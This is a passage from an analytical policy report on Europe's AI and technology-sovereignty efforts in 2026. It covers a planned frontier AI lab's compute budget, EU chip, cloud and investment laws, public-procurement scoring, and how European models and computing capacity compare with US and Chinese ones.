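Meta reported using 30.8 million GPU-hours to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, a leading open-weight model in 2024. EFAI's allowance would cover three such training runs a year. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported only 2.8 million GPU-hours for its V3 model, released at the end of 2024, though this excluded earlier experiments. EFAI could therefore test new ideas on fairly large models, but it could not keep up with the companies that train the most capable ones. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* describes EFAI as a lab for frontier models that would help reduce reliance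 on American and Chinese providers. The planned computing time is too small for that role unless EFAI finds a much more efficient method.

A promise of GPU-hours is also imprecise, because some chips are faster than others. NVIDIA's A100, released in 2020 and still used in some European public supercomputers, does roughly a third as much work per hour as the H100 that Meta used. If the governments supplied time on older machines, the same 100 million hours would provide far less computation.

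It also matters whether the processors are in one place. Without a fast network between them, 11,400 GPUs scattered over seven countries could run many small experiments but not one big one. The EU's planned AI gigafactories would solve this problem. Each is to have at least 100,000 advanced chips, according to the Associated Press report *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* (McNeil, 2026). On a machine that size, EFAI would use up its annual allowance in 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. But bidding to build the gigafactories only opened in July 2026, so the lab will have to begin on existing supercomputers, where it will compete for time with climate scientists, chemists and other users.

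AMD has a commercial interest in which machines EFAI uses. Its chips will power LUMI-AI, a €387.8 million public supercomputer due in Finland in the second half of 2027 (Hart (2026), in *AMD Wins €387.8M Europe AI Supercomputer Deal*). NVIDIA leads partly because researchers have written software for its chips. If EFAI's researchers worked on LUMI-AI and published their software, AMD would get some of the same advantage.

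### Research beyond large language models

The Élysée put the lab's research aims under the heading "Beyond Large Language Models". A large language model learns by predicting text. Training raises the probability *p(xₜ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₜ)* that the model assigns to the actual next word, given the words so far, *x₁* to *xₜ*. This method has worked very well for writing and programming, but a description of a falling cup contains much less information about motion than the fall itself.

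One alternative is a world model, which predicts how a physical situation will change. Le Fil IA gives models of the physical world as an example of what EFAI will study. In February, *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, 2026) listed world models among the initiative's early priorities, along with AI agents and AI for physical machines.

A world model takes the current state *s* and an action *a* and predicts the next state *s′*. Training reduces the error ‖*f(s, a)* − *s′*‖², the squared distance between the predicted state and the real one. A robot's software can then use the model to simulate a thousand ways of gripping a cup and carry out the one with the best predicted result. The crash predictor that BMW and Mistral are developing is similar but covers only one kind of event, whereas a general world model would have to handle situations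 that its developers had not chosen in advance.

Predicting every pixel of a video wastes computation, because most pixels show things that don't matter, such as leaves moving behind a car. Yann LeCun has proposed predicting a compressed description of the scene instead. An encoder *e* turns each state into a short list of numbers, and a predictor *f* uses the current state's description and an action *a* to predict the next state's description. Training reduces the error ‖*f(e(s), a)* − *e(s′)*‖², where *s* is the current state and *s′* is the next. If the encoder gives every scene the same description, the error falls to zero but the model is useless. Researchers have to add further conditions to the training to prevent this problem, called collapse.

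Errors also build up over time, because each prediction becomes the starting point for the next. If every step makes the error 1% larger, it will be 2.7 times as large after 100 steps.

Nobody knows whether world models will overtake language models or become one component of systems built around language models. But a newcomer with 11,400 GPUs has good reason to bet on world models, because it would almost certainly stay behind the American companies if it copied their approach with a small fraction of their hardware.

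Physical AI also needs data from machines, and Siemens, Airbus and BMW have a lot of it. They would be natural partners for EFAI, but they may not want to give commercially sensitive data to a lab committed to open science. That could be one reason none of them is a named partner.

### Can nobody else pay for it?

The founders argue that this research is "too long-term for private venture capital alone", yet needs more computing power and engineering than academic labs have.

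The second half of the argument is convincing. The European Research Council's Advanced Grant, one of the EU's most prestigious research awards, is normally worth up to €2.5 million over five years. A professor who spent all of it on computing, leaving nothing to pay students, could run fewer than 30 GPUs for those five years at €2 per GPU-hour.

The claim about venture capital is weaker, because investors have put large sums into world models. LeCun's company AMI Labs raised about $1 billion in March 2026. In September, AMD itself bet $8.2 billion on the virtual worlds of the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li (Euronews' *Nvidia rival AMD bets $8.2bn on the 'godmother of AI'* (2026)). That is about nine times the combined commitments of EFAI's private partners.

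A better argument for public support is that EFAI intends to publish its work. Private investors want to keep competitors from using the discoveries they pay for, so they tend to fund less open research than would be useful to everyone. But when research is open, the benefits may go elsewhere. In 2017 Google published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT. A European breakthrough could likewise make money for a company in California, particularly one with 20 times as many GPUs.

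The founders hope that some researchers will leave to start companies in Europe, which would keep some of the benefit there. This is plausible, because much of the practical knowledge behind a new method never gets into the published paper. But those companies would need to find capital in Europe, which EFAI does not provide.

### The legal form and the timetable

The founders plan to run EFAI through a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC), a legal body through which several EU countries can jointly own and run a digital project. The EU created this type of body in December 2022. At least three member states have to apply, and the Commission then assesses their plan and sets up the consortium by a formal decision. Companies may join, but the member states must together hold a majority of the votes, however much the other members pay. Schwarz Digits, AMD and the other private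 partners may therefore supply most of the money while governments control the consortium.

Telecompaper expects EFAI to start operating in the second quarter of 2027, four to seven months after the launch. Earlier consortia took longer, according to the European Commission's *Progress report on multi-country projects* (2026). The Commission established a language technology consortium in February 2024, which became fully operational 11 months later, in January 2025. A consortium for digital models of cities, established the same day, did not appoint a director until November 2025. A blockchain consortium took about 17 months to get its director into office.

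Those were the first three, and officials have gained experience since. Five of EFAI's seven countries (France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg and the Netherlands) already belong to an EDIC for open-source software and other shared digital resources. The Commission has also promised to fast-track EFAI's approvals. Even so, a working lab by June 2027 seems unlikely unless it starts in a temporary form, perhaps inside an existing institute.

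The European Future AI Initiative looks like the earlier European Frontier AI Initiative with more countries and a new name. France, Germany and the Commission had planned that non-profit for the first quarter of 2026, according to *Frontier AI initiative*, a briefing from the think tank Centre for Future Generations. Bertuzzi reported in February that its funding, location and leadership were still undecided. The project therefore already appears to be late.

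EFAI will contribute little to the short race that worries the Commission's AI envoy, Jim Hagemann Snabe. Euronews' *Europe has 12-18 months to catch up with US and China* (2026) reported his estimate on 30 November, which puts the deadline between late 2027 and May 2028. Even if the lab opened on time, it would be at most 14 months old by then.

### Leadership and reception

The founders do not seem to have named a director or a site at the launch. EFAI has an advisory committee, whose members include Piotr Sankowski, head of Poland's IDEAS research institute (Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026)).

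Sankowski evidently thinks Europe should spend a lot more on AI. Interia Biznes' *Liderzy nauki, biznesu i technologii biją na alarm ws. AI* (2026) reported that two weeks before the launch, he joined the appeal by LeCun and others for more AI money in the next EU budget. The appeal had 54 signatories, according to Rzeczpospolita's *„Lista 54”. Czołowi naukowcy i przedsiębiorcy wzywają Brukselę do inwestycji w AI* (2026).

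Researchers have not yet said much about EFAI because it is so new, but they had debated similar projects for some time. CFG supported the forerunner because a non-profit would be free from commercial pressure to release products quickly. It wanted the lab to concentrate on reliable models that people can understand and control. It also warned against making decisions by consensus, which will be hard to avoid with seven governments. Finally, it called for tight security around sensitive research. This conflicts with EFAI's commitment to open science, and the founders will have to decide which discoveries, if any, to keep secret.

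The sharpest disagreement is over scale. In a separate proposal for a "CERN for AI", modelled on the European physics laboratory, CFG estimated that Europe would need €30 billion to €35 billion in the first three years, about 30 times EFAI's starting budget. Jakob Uszkoreit, a German computer scientist who helped invent the transformer, wants to build a European AI with his own team. In June he put the cost at €50 billion, partly to pay for data centres that would be available quickly (*KI-Pionier Uszkoreit will europäische KI bauen* (2026)). These figures suggest that EFAI will need a far richer partner to turn any discovery into a leading model. They don't prove that €1 billion is too little for EFAI itself, because both are for much larger projects than a research lab.

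The German innovation agency SPRIND has chosen a different method. It is funding up to ten competing teams with up to €25 million each and dropping some after every round. After two years, up to three will remain, and SPRIND will help each of them raise as much as €1 billion for its own lab. SPRIND writes in *What if the next frontier lab was yours to build?* that it bets "on the race not on the horse". Funding several teams lowers the risk of backing the wrong idea, but a single lab can give one team much more computing power. Germany is paying for the competition and has also joined EFAI, and doing both is sensible while nobody knows what will succeed language models.

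Other researchers doubt that Europe should concentrate on general AI. When the German government announced a partnership with Nvidia in October, Glauner, Ommer and colleagues (2026) assessed it in *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität* for the Science Media Center, a service for journalists. They considered the deal sensible but no substitute for European hardware and software, and saw Europe's best chance of catching up in specific applications. Their caution about Nvidia applies equally to AMD's role in EFAI, and the applications they favour are closer to the eight companies' work than to EFAI's open-ended research.

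## How does the pledge fit the EU's laws and funds for technological sovereignty?

The pledge fits the direction of EU policy, but few of the laws and funds that could help the eight companies were ready in December 2026. The computing capacity that Mistral and ASML plan could benefit most from them, followed by the chip design centres.

Much of the agenda comes from Mario Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness. Draghi recommended an EU law on cloud computing and AI because he thought Europe needed both for long-term growth, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). He wanted Europe to keep a foothold where sovereignty matters most, such as in security and encryption, which is a narrower aim than making a European version of every product.

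The Commission answered on 3 June 2026 with the Tech Sovereignty Package. It contains two proposed laws, Chips Act 2.0 and the Cloud and AI Development Act (CADA), along with a strategy for open-source software and a roadmap for AI in energy. Open Future's *European Technological Sovereignty Package* (2026) lists €200 billion for data centres by 2036, an extra €120 billion for semiconductors, €100 billion for gigafactories, AI and cloud services, and €2 billion for open-source software. These add up to €422 billion, but most of that is a target for what public and private investors together might spend, not money the Commission has.

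In Paris, von der Leyen advised investing where dependence is riskiest. Taken literally, her advice favours some of the companies' projects over others and would put public money into computing capacity and chips first. Three non-EU companies control over 70% of the European cloud market, according to the European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), and Europe buys most of its AI chips from abroad. Airbus and BMW depend much less on foreign companies to design aircraft and cars.

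### Supply: chips and gigafactories

The first Chips Act, from 2023, aimed to raise Europe's share of the world semiconductor market to 20% by 2030. Evertiq's *EU proposes Chips Act 2.0 and Cloud and AI Act* (2026) notes criticism that this was unlikely, and the EU still accounts for less than 10% of world production. The Act did attract investment, however. The Commission has approved national subsidies for new kinds of chip facility in more than 20 decisions, which bring public and private investment to over €33 billion, according to its *Commission marks more than 20 investments to boost semiconductor supply*.

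The European Parliamentary Research Service's *Chips act 2.0* (2026) describes the 2023 Chips Act as focusing too much on very large factories and too little on advanced design, materials and demand from industry. A chip factory needs customers who bring it designs, and Europe has few companies that design AI chips.

Chips Act 2.0 would correct this. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation (Chips Act 2.0)* (2026) lists design first among its actions. The proposal also includes faster permits, "strategic projects" and public purchasing of new technology, as Digital Watch's *EU proposes Chips Act 2.0 to strengthen semiconductor ecosystem* explains. The design centres that BMW, Siemens, Airbus and ASML promised clearly fit the proposal's focus on design. Help with the cost of prototypes would be worth more to them than faster permits, which would do little for a design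 centre because it is mostly engineers, computers and software licences.

The main dispute is over money. Brans (2026) reported in *Chips Act 2.0 Puts Demand at Center of Europe’s Semiconductor Strategy* that the proposal leaves the biggest funding questions to the talks on the next EU budget. In July the trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2026) asked for at least €20 billion from that budget for semiconductors. That is about 40% of the roughly €50 billion the Commission wants to set aside for all digital technology, so more money for chips could leave less for computing capacity.

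National ministers debated the proposal on 24 September, according to the Council of the EU's *Competitiveness Council* (2026). An automated legislative tracker, BILL's *Chips Act 2.0* (2026), still listed it as being at first reading on 19 November. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, must both approve it.

The AI gigafactories are further along. The Council adopted their legal basis on 16 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Council adopted position on proposal for a regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173*. Bidding opened in July. The Associated Press put the EU's offer at $11.4 billion for seven sites, or about $1.6 billion each.

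The EU's offer would cover only about an eighth of the cost of a gigafactory with 100,000 chips. Such a site would need 200 to 250 megawatts. At €50 billion per gigawatt, the price Macron gave for his own target, it would cost €10 billion to €12.5 billion. Private investors would have to provide most of the rest, and they will want evidence that the site will have customers.

Mistral and ASML could bid to have their computing capacity count as a gigafactory. Macron wants the EU to apply sovereignty criteria when it chooses gigafactory sites. This would give Mistral an advantage over an American cloud company, even though both would probably use NVIDIA's processors.

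### Demand: cloud rules and public purchasing

European companies' share of the European cloud market fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered since. With CADA, the Commission wants to use public purchasing to change that. The proposal would sort cloud services into four "Union assurance levels":

- **Level 1** is the minimum for any public body that buys cloud services. Providers assess themselves.
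- **Levels 2 and 3** require an outside audit. A company under foreign control can reach level 3 if the EU has recognised its home country as offering sufficient assurances.
- **Level 4** requires an audit and full EU control. Belfer Center's *EU Tech Sovereignty Package* (2026) reports that only 1% of public-sector data would need it, mainly in defence, national security and critical infrastructure.

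Each government would assess which of its activities matter to public order. Those activities would have to use level 2, 3 or 4, and the others could stay at level 1. Public buyers would also have to apply "Union added value" criteria, which reward bids that benefit the EU.

Under CADA, online access to an AI system counts as a cloud service, but the system itself and its model do not. The levels therefore depend on who runs the service, so a European host could apparently reach a high level while offering an American model. This helps Mistral more as an owner of data centres than as a developer of models. The added-value criteria, however, cover AI systems, so they could help Mistral's models too. SAP could also benefit if it sells Mistral's models to governments on European servers.

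The law itself would cost the EU very little. The Commission expects to need 25 staff, 15 of whom already work there, and plans to cover much of the extra administrative cost with fees.

CADA has drawn opposing criticisms. In June, business associations for companies from the United States, Japan, Britain and other countries wrote to ministers to defend an open market (CCIA's *Joint statement by international industry associations* (2026)). Some critics, mostly from outside the EU, call the proposal discriminatory, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service. But *The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal* (2026), a report by Irion with Zuzanna Warso of the think tank Open Future, concludes that CADA is "more likely to preserve the status quo".

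Irion and Warso seem closer to the truth. If full EU control is necessary for only 1% of public data, American providers can compete for most of the rest. The Commission probably chose public order as the threshold for legal reasons. Under a World Trade Organization agreement, the EU has promised the United States, Japan and others access to many public contracts, with exceptions for public order. The threshold protects CADA from a trade complaint but also limits how much business it can bring to European companies. The size of that limit depends on the national risk assessments, because a government could put many of its activities at level 2 or 3.

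Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that in November, members of the European Parliament working on CADA wanted it to increase Europe's control over essential technologies and help its tech industry grow. Parliament and the Council have an equal say in the law, and neither had adopted it by the time of the summit.

Two other proposals, the Industrial Accelerator Act and the public procurement act, deal with European content outside the cloud. Industry ministers debated both on 3 December, the day after the summit, according to the Council of the EU's *Competitiveness Council (Internal market and industry)* (2026). The Industrial Accelerator Act concerns manufacturing, so it matters more to BMW than to Mistral. The Commission left data centres out of the act and gave them their own rules in CADA.

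### Capital: four funds and a plan for savings

Europe attracts only about 5% of the world's venture capital, the Financial Times reported, as cited by Stanciuc (2026), in *EU proposes €50bn Sovereign Tech Equity Fund for AI and quantum*. The EU has several funds in place or in preparation to make up for this:

| Fund | Size | Main source of money | Stage in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
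| Scaleup Europe Fund | €5 billion target | EU research budget and other investors | Investing since autumn |
| European Tech Champions Initiative 2.0 | €80 billion of investment, as a target | European Investment Bank, member states and others | Launched in July |
| STEF | €50 billion | Pooled public funds | Proposed on 25 November |
| European Competitiveness Fund, digital part | About €50 billion | EU budget for 2028–2034 | In negotiation |

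The Scaleup Europe Fund is the only one known to have invested in any of the eight companies, through Mistral's September round. The Commission completed the legal steps on 4 August and gave EQT the power to choose investments "independently and on market terms" (European Commission (2026)). That reduces the risk of political favours but also means the fund will avoid projects that private investors consider too risky. The Commission hopes to expand the fund to €25 billion.

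The Tech Champions Initiative puts money into investment funds, which invest in companies. It should help create more than 100 funds, including up to 45 very large ones that could invest an average of €200 million in each company, according to Boursorama's *ICTE 2.0* (2026). At Macron's price, €200 million would pay for only about four megawatts of computing capacity.

STEF is meant for larger, riskier and longer-term investments. Kitson (2026) reported in *EU plans to set up €50bn fund to support European tech companies* that the Commission wants to buy substantial stakes in technology companies so that they stay in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, told reporters that "no company should be obliged to leave Europe due to lack of finance". In March the think tank CEPS (2026) had argued for a similar fund for quantum technology alone, because quantum companies often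 run out of money between a working prototype and large-scale production. The Commission extended the idea to all the technologies it considers critical, which could include AI, semiconductors and space connectivity, according to Hürriyet Daily News.

Nobody has published a firm starting date for STEF. Its legal basis is in the Quantum Act, which the Commission proposed on the same day and which Parliament and the Council still have to pass. The first Chips Act took 19 months from proposal to entry into force. At that speed, the Quantum Act would take effect around June 2028. In a joint statement published in September, France and the Netherlands wanted STEF to help fill the gap before the European Competitiveness Fund starts. That will be difficult, because the Competitiveness Fund should begin in January 2028.

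It is also unclear whether public officials can choose companies well for STEF. Private investors avoid some companies because the returns would take too long, and others because they are bad businesses. A fund set up to take risks that others refuse will attract both kinds. The €50 billion is ten times the Scaleup Europe Fund's target, but only about 6% to 7% of the extra investment that Draghi thought Europe needed each year.

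The European Competitiveness Fund is the main source of EU money for the whole package, but governments still disagree about its size. Companies could apply to it for several of the pledge's projects, but not before 2028.

The Savings and Investments Union, a set of laws to make it easier for Europeans to invest their savings across borders, could eventually provide much more money than any of these funds. Households in the EU keep around €10 trillion in bank deposits, so moving 1% of that into companies would raise €100 billion, twice the size of STEF. Governments are still negotiating important parts of the laws. Luxembourg and Ireland, which have large fund industries, have resisted giving an EU authority more power to supervise those industries.

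Mistral is the only one of the eight companies that clearly needs help finding shareholders, since the others can raise money on the stock market. Public capital would matter to the other seven mainly if they set up new joint companies, such as one for the chip design centres.

### The argument over buying European

The best argument for European preference is scale. Writing cloud software costs nearly the same whether 10 million people use it or 500 million. Suppose the software costs €1 billion a year and serving each user costs another €50. A European provider with 10 million users then spends €150 per user, while an American rival with 500 million users spends €52. If public contracts bring the European provider to 50 million users, its costs fall to €70 per user, which closes most of the gap without any improvement in its engineers.

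Market forces alone may not close the gap, because customers choose the cheaper supplier before the European one can grow. Supporters can point to the fall in European cloud providers' market share while the market was open, and to the Buy American law that the United States has had since 1933. In the letter that DIGITALEUROPE published a year after Draghi's report, two of the eight companies, SAP and Nokia, asked for procurement that strengthens Europe's digital industry.

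Critics answer that buyers pay more until European providers grow, which may never happen. If the European provider stays at 10 million users, governments will keep paying nearly three times the American company's costs. Gary Hufbauer and Euijin Jung of the Peterson Institute for International Economics estimated in 2020 that American rules on buying domestic goods cost taxpayers more than $250,000 a year for every job they saved. CADA's main purpose is not to create jobs, but the estimate shows how expensive a broad preference can become.

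The histories of ASML and SAP, two of the eight companies, also support the critics. In *Europe has produced tech champions*, a paper for the Centre for European Reform, Green (2026) argues that ASML beat its Japanese competitor Nikon partly because it used the best technology from other companies, while Nikon tried to develop more of its own. ASML's light sources came from Cymer, an American company that it later bought, and Samsung, Intel and TSMC helped finance its most advanced machines. SAP moved its software to the cloud with the help of American providers. Both companies might be smaller today if Europe had required them to buy European technology.

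However, ASML built this supply chain when the US government was less willing to use American technology as leverage over its allies. Green accepts that the EU is right to improve its economic security, and mainly warns against cutting companies off from good foreign technology.

Retaliation is a serious risk for these eight companies in particular because most of them earn a great deal outside Europe. In December 2025 the US Trade Representative's office named Mistral, SAP and Siemens among the European companies that could face American restrictions in response to EU digital rules. A preference that won Mistral a few government contracts could lose Siemens or Airbus far more business in the United States.

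Preference could also protect large European companies from small ones. Connect Europe (2026), which represents telecom operators, supports CADA but worries that special zones for data centres would let "a few large actors" crowd out other useful projects. Its members have an interest in smaller sites close to their networks, but the criticism would still apply to a project by Europe's most valuable technology company and its best-funded AI developer.

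Member states are divided along similar lines. In December 2025 they agreed to define digital sovereignty as open, risk-based and globally cooperative, while Germany pressed for more ambition (Europe.Table's *Telecoms Council* (2025)). France has long wanted broader preferences, and the Dutch moved towards the French position in September. Sweden, Finland and several other trade-dependent countries have been more wary, even though Ericsson and Nokia could benefit.

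The two sides disagree most about ordinary purchases, such as office software for a town hall. The case for preferring European suppliers is much stronger where a sudden cut-off would stop a hospital or an army from working, because the extra cost then buys protection as well as a chance for those suppliers to grow. CADA's audited levels are meant for such uses. Its added-value criteria go further and would need a better justification than security.

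### A computing site by Mistral and ASML

Imagine that Mistral and ASML want to build a 200-megawatt data centre in France. At Macron's price it would cost about €10 billion.

The companies would first need planning, environmental and grid permits from the French authorities. CADA would require France to designate "acceleration zones" for data centres, with easier permits and a single office to handle them. Outside a zone, the companies could ask the Commission to name their data centre a "strategic project". They would have to show that it was especially innovative or sustainable, or that it would spread computing capacity more evenly across the EU. A site near Paris would do little to spread capacity, because the area is already one of Europe's main data-centre hubs. France's low-carbon nuclear power might help the companies make the case for sustainability.

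The companies could bid for gigafactory support now. The Scaleup Europe Fund could buy more shares in Mistral, but its entire €5 billion would cover only half the €10 billion cost of Mistral's site. STEF could cover the full cost, but that would take a fifth of the fund. Any French subsidy would normally need the Commission's approval. Mistral could also ask the Commission to recognise one of its models as a "frontier AI priority project". That could give it time on publicly supported computers, which would help it train models before its own site opens.

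The purchasing rules would apply once Mistral wanted to sell cloud services to public bodies. It could assess itself for level 1, or pay an auditor and apply to the French authorities for a higher level. As a French company, it could aim for level 4. Foreign shareholders such as Samsung would be a problem only if they gave control of Mistral to someone outside the EU. The Commission wants to deal with risks from foreign hardware, such as NVIDIA's chips, mainly through a revised Cybersecurity Act.

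Mistral would have to compete with Amazon and Microsoft for a contract at level 1, and the added-value criteria could decide the result. Suppose a ministry gives 60 points for price, 30 for quality and 10 for Union added value. The cheapest bid gets all 60 price points, and a more expensive bid gets 60 × (lowest price ÷ its own price). An American company bids €10 million and gets no points for added value. Mistral offers the same quality and gets all 10. If Mistral bid €12 million, it would get 50 points for price and the two bids would tie, so it could charge almost 20% more and still win. If added value counted for only 5 points, the limit would be about 9%.

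None of this would apply to ASML, CMA CGM and the other private customers that have already ordered computing capacity from Mistral. CADA lets private companies in important sectors assess their dependence on foreign clouds, but it does not require them to switch.

Macron wants a gigawatt before the end of 2028, so work on most of it would have to start in 2027. CADA might not be law by then, and France would still need time to designate its zones. Mistral and ASML will therefore probably have to build their first site under today's permit rules and pay for it mainly with private money.

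## How far is Europe behind, and what could the projects change?

Europe is far behind the United States in general AI models, computing capacity and investment. It also trails China in models. It leads the world in lithography, and its companies are strong in telecoms equipment and industrial software. The pledge's computing project addresses Europe's biggest weakness, and the car and aircraft projects build on its strengths.

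### Models

Mistral previewed its best model, Large 4, on 6 October 2026 and released it as an open-weight model on 29 October. It has about 1.05 trillion parameters, the numerical settings that training adjusts. It uses only 49 billion of them for each token (a word or part of a word) because it sends the token through a few specialised sub-networks and skips the rest, as Maier explains in *Le Chonk on the Scales* (2026). This lets the model store a lot of knowledge without needing much computation for each token.

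The testing company Artificial Analysis ranks models by its Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests of office work, programming, science and general knowledge. Large 4 scores 26, according to Artificial Analysis' *Mistral*. The leading American model scores 65, according to Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*. Most of the other scores below date from late October, when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced the current version of the index.

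| Model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic (US) | 65 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic (US) | 58 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI (US) | 57 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google (US) | 50 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot (China) | 46 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic (US) | 36 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek (China) | 32 |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai (China) | 32 |
| Large 4 | Mistral (France) | 26 |

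A model that scores 52 is not necessarily twice as capable as one that scores 26, but the ranking is still informative. Europe's best model, Large 4, ranks below Haiku, the smallest model in Anthropic's current range. Large 4 also costs $2.06 per task on the index, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol costs $1.27 and scores 55.

But Mistral is improving quickly. Its next-best model, Medium 3.5, scores only 5. In the three weeks between Large 4's preview and its release, Mistral trained it further with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from feedback. This raised its score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, from 28% to 41%, as Nolan reported in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (2026). GLM-5.3 scored about the same, while Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 67%.

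Mistral calls Large 4 the best open-weight model for coding. That was plausible at its release, because Moonshot had not yet published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. In blind comparisons that Mistral published, human graders preferred Large 4's code to GLM-5.3's on 64% of prompts, but preferred Claude Opus 5.5's code to Large 4's on 78%. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, also called Large 4 the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, although two Chinese models are ahead of it in Mistral's own chart.

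*Mistral's new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) may give the fairest description of how far Europe is behind. The preview of Large 4 was the best model from outside the United States and China, but open models from four Chinese companies beat it.

### Computing capacity

Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 NVIDIA processors in a 10-megawatt cluster in France. Stock called that "a fraction of what all the competitors use". Elon Musk's xAI was already using 60 times as many processors in July 2025. Even EFAI should get the equivalent of three times Large 4's cluster.

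Hardware does not explain the whole gap. American export controls limit Chinese developers' access to the best chips, but their models still beat Mistral's. Mistral's 3,800 processors would need about a month to supply the GPU-hours that DeepSeek reported for V3. Newer Chinese models probably took much more computing, but Mistral's cluster is clearly large enough for serious work.

Mistral is now building far more capacity. It raised $830 million for its data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, which will hold 13,800 NVIDIA GB300 processors, according to CRN's *Mistral AI Raises $830M For Nvidia Data Center With 13,800 GPUs*. w.media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* (2026) describes a 10-megawatt site at Les Ulis, also south of Paris, that will run trained models. Mistral has also announced a €1.2 billion data centre in Sweden and wants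 200 megawatts across Europe by the end of 2027, IO+ reported.

After that, Mistral plans to reach up to one gigawatt by 2030. IO+ also reports that Mistral is planning a 1.4-gigawatt campus in France with NVIDIA and MGX, an Emirati investment fund. The two plans may overlap, so adding them could count some capacity twice. In 2025, OpenAI and its partners set a target of 10 gigawatts for Stargate, their American data-centre project.

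The $830 million for 44 megawatts works out to about $19 billion per gigawatt, roughly a third of the €50 billion that Macron mentioned for his own target. The money may cover only part of the site's cost. Macron's figure was for five years, so it could include electricity and replacement chips.

Christophe Fouquet made the only regional comparison from the eight companies. He said that the United States buys 80% of the world's most advanced chips, according to The Next Web. In 2025, the research group Epoch AI similarly estimated that the United States had about three quarters of the performance of the large GPU clusters known to the group, and China about 15%.

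Fouquet's figure is based on who buys the chips, and American cloud companies put some of theirs in European data centres. Those chips can serve European customers quickly and under European data protection law, but American companies still control them. The figure therefore overstates Europe's shortage of nearby computing capacity but is a fair guide to its shortage of European-controlled capacity.

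More money would not remove every obstacle. Mistral's planned gigawatt of computing capacity needs connections to electricity grids that have little room for new users, as The Next Web's *Five of Europe’s biggest companies just bought compute Mistral has not built* pointed out. Grid operators can take years to provide a connection.

### Investment and revenue

Mistral says its €3 billion round in September was the largest equity investment ever in a privately owned European technology company (Landauro and Howcroft, *French AI company Mistral hits $24 billion valuation in funding round*). OpenAI arranged a round of up to $40 billion in 2025.

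Investors valued Mistral at $24 billion, compared with $852 billion for OpenAI and $965 billion for Anthropic. Mistral expects to reach $1 billion in annual recurring revenue, which is the current rate of sales from continuing contracts projected over a year, by the end of 2026. OpenAI was already bringing in about $20 billion a year at the end of 2025.

China's progress suggests that success in AI depends on more than investment. Stanford University's AI Index put private AI investment in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China. The Chinese figure excludes most state support, but Chinese developers still seem to have got much further per dollar than European ones.

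The summit's sums look small beside American plans. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments in its November 2026 filing, or roughly €770 billion at September's exchange rate. That is more than 250 times the €3 billion in projects that the 80 other companies presented in Paris, and about 15 times Macron's €50 billion.

The comparison excludes the eight companies' budgets for their own projects, which are unpublished and could be the largest part of the European total. It also excludes their research spending of more than €40 billion a year. The €3 billion has no stated period, and Anthropic's commitments run over many years.

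Anthropic also has to earn or raise the money for its commitments. If customers buy less AI than it expects, those commitments will become a burden, and a European company that had waited could rent spare capacity cheaply. Anthropic is also buying capacity to train and run general models for customers worldwide. A program that predicts car crashes needs much less capacity, so a carmaker can succeed with a budget that would be far too small for a frontier developer.

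### Chips and the layers where Europe is strong

Europe has no equivalent of NVIDIA, which designs AI processors, or of TSMC, which makes them. Its most advanced chip factory is in Ireland and belongs to Intel, an American company. TSMC and three European partners are building a factory in Dresden, but it will make older types of chip, mainly for cars and industry.

Cars and industry are also European chipmakers' strongest markets. Infineon, NXP and STMicroelectronics are among the world's largest suppliers of automotive chips. The pledge's design centres would add the high-performance chips that Europe lacks for these markets. TSMC would probably have to make the most advanced of them in Taiwan, so the centres would reduce Europe's dependence on American designers but not on Asian factories.

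ASML's lead in lithography comes from the light its machines use. The smallest feature a machine can print is roughly *k₁* × *λ* ÷ *NA*, where *λ* is the wavelength of the light. *NA*, the numerical aperture, describes how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and *k₁* depends on how well the factory controls the process. With *k₁* at 0.3, a machine with 193-nanometre light and an aperture of 1.35 prints features of about 43 nanometres. ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines use 13.5-nanometre light, so they can print features of about 12 nanometres even with an aperture of only 0.33.

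No other company sells extreme ultraviolet machines. But Green notes that American national laboratories and Sematech, an American industry consortium, contributed strongly to lithography research. The United States therefore helped create Europe's greatest advantage in AI, and it still supplies some of the machines' parts.

In telecoms equipment, Ericsson and Nokia compete with Huawei for the lead, and no American company sells complete mobile networks on the same scale. Green traces Ericsson and Nokia's success partly to GSM, the digital phone standard that European companies and governments developed together in the 1980s and 1990s. Much of the world adopted GSM while American companies were still backing rival standards.

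GSM is probably the best precedent for the pledge, because it gave companies a large market without requiring them to merge first. That advantage has faded. Börje Ekholm, Ericsson's outgoing head, complained in June that fragmentation left no one with the scale to compete. The Next Web put the average number of customers per operator at five million in Europe and 450 million in China.

Siemens and SAP give Europe a similar strength in software for factories and offices. Despite these strengths, Europe's share of the market value of the world's technology, media and telecom companies fell from 30% in 2000 to 7% in 2024, according to Green.

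### Why access became a political issue

The US export-control directive of June 2026 forced Anthropic to suspend access to its two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for nearly three weeks. Export controls used to apply mainly to goods that crossed a border. With an AI service, the model stays on the provider's computers and foreign customers use it over the internet, so the provider can cut them off within minutes.

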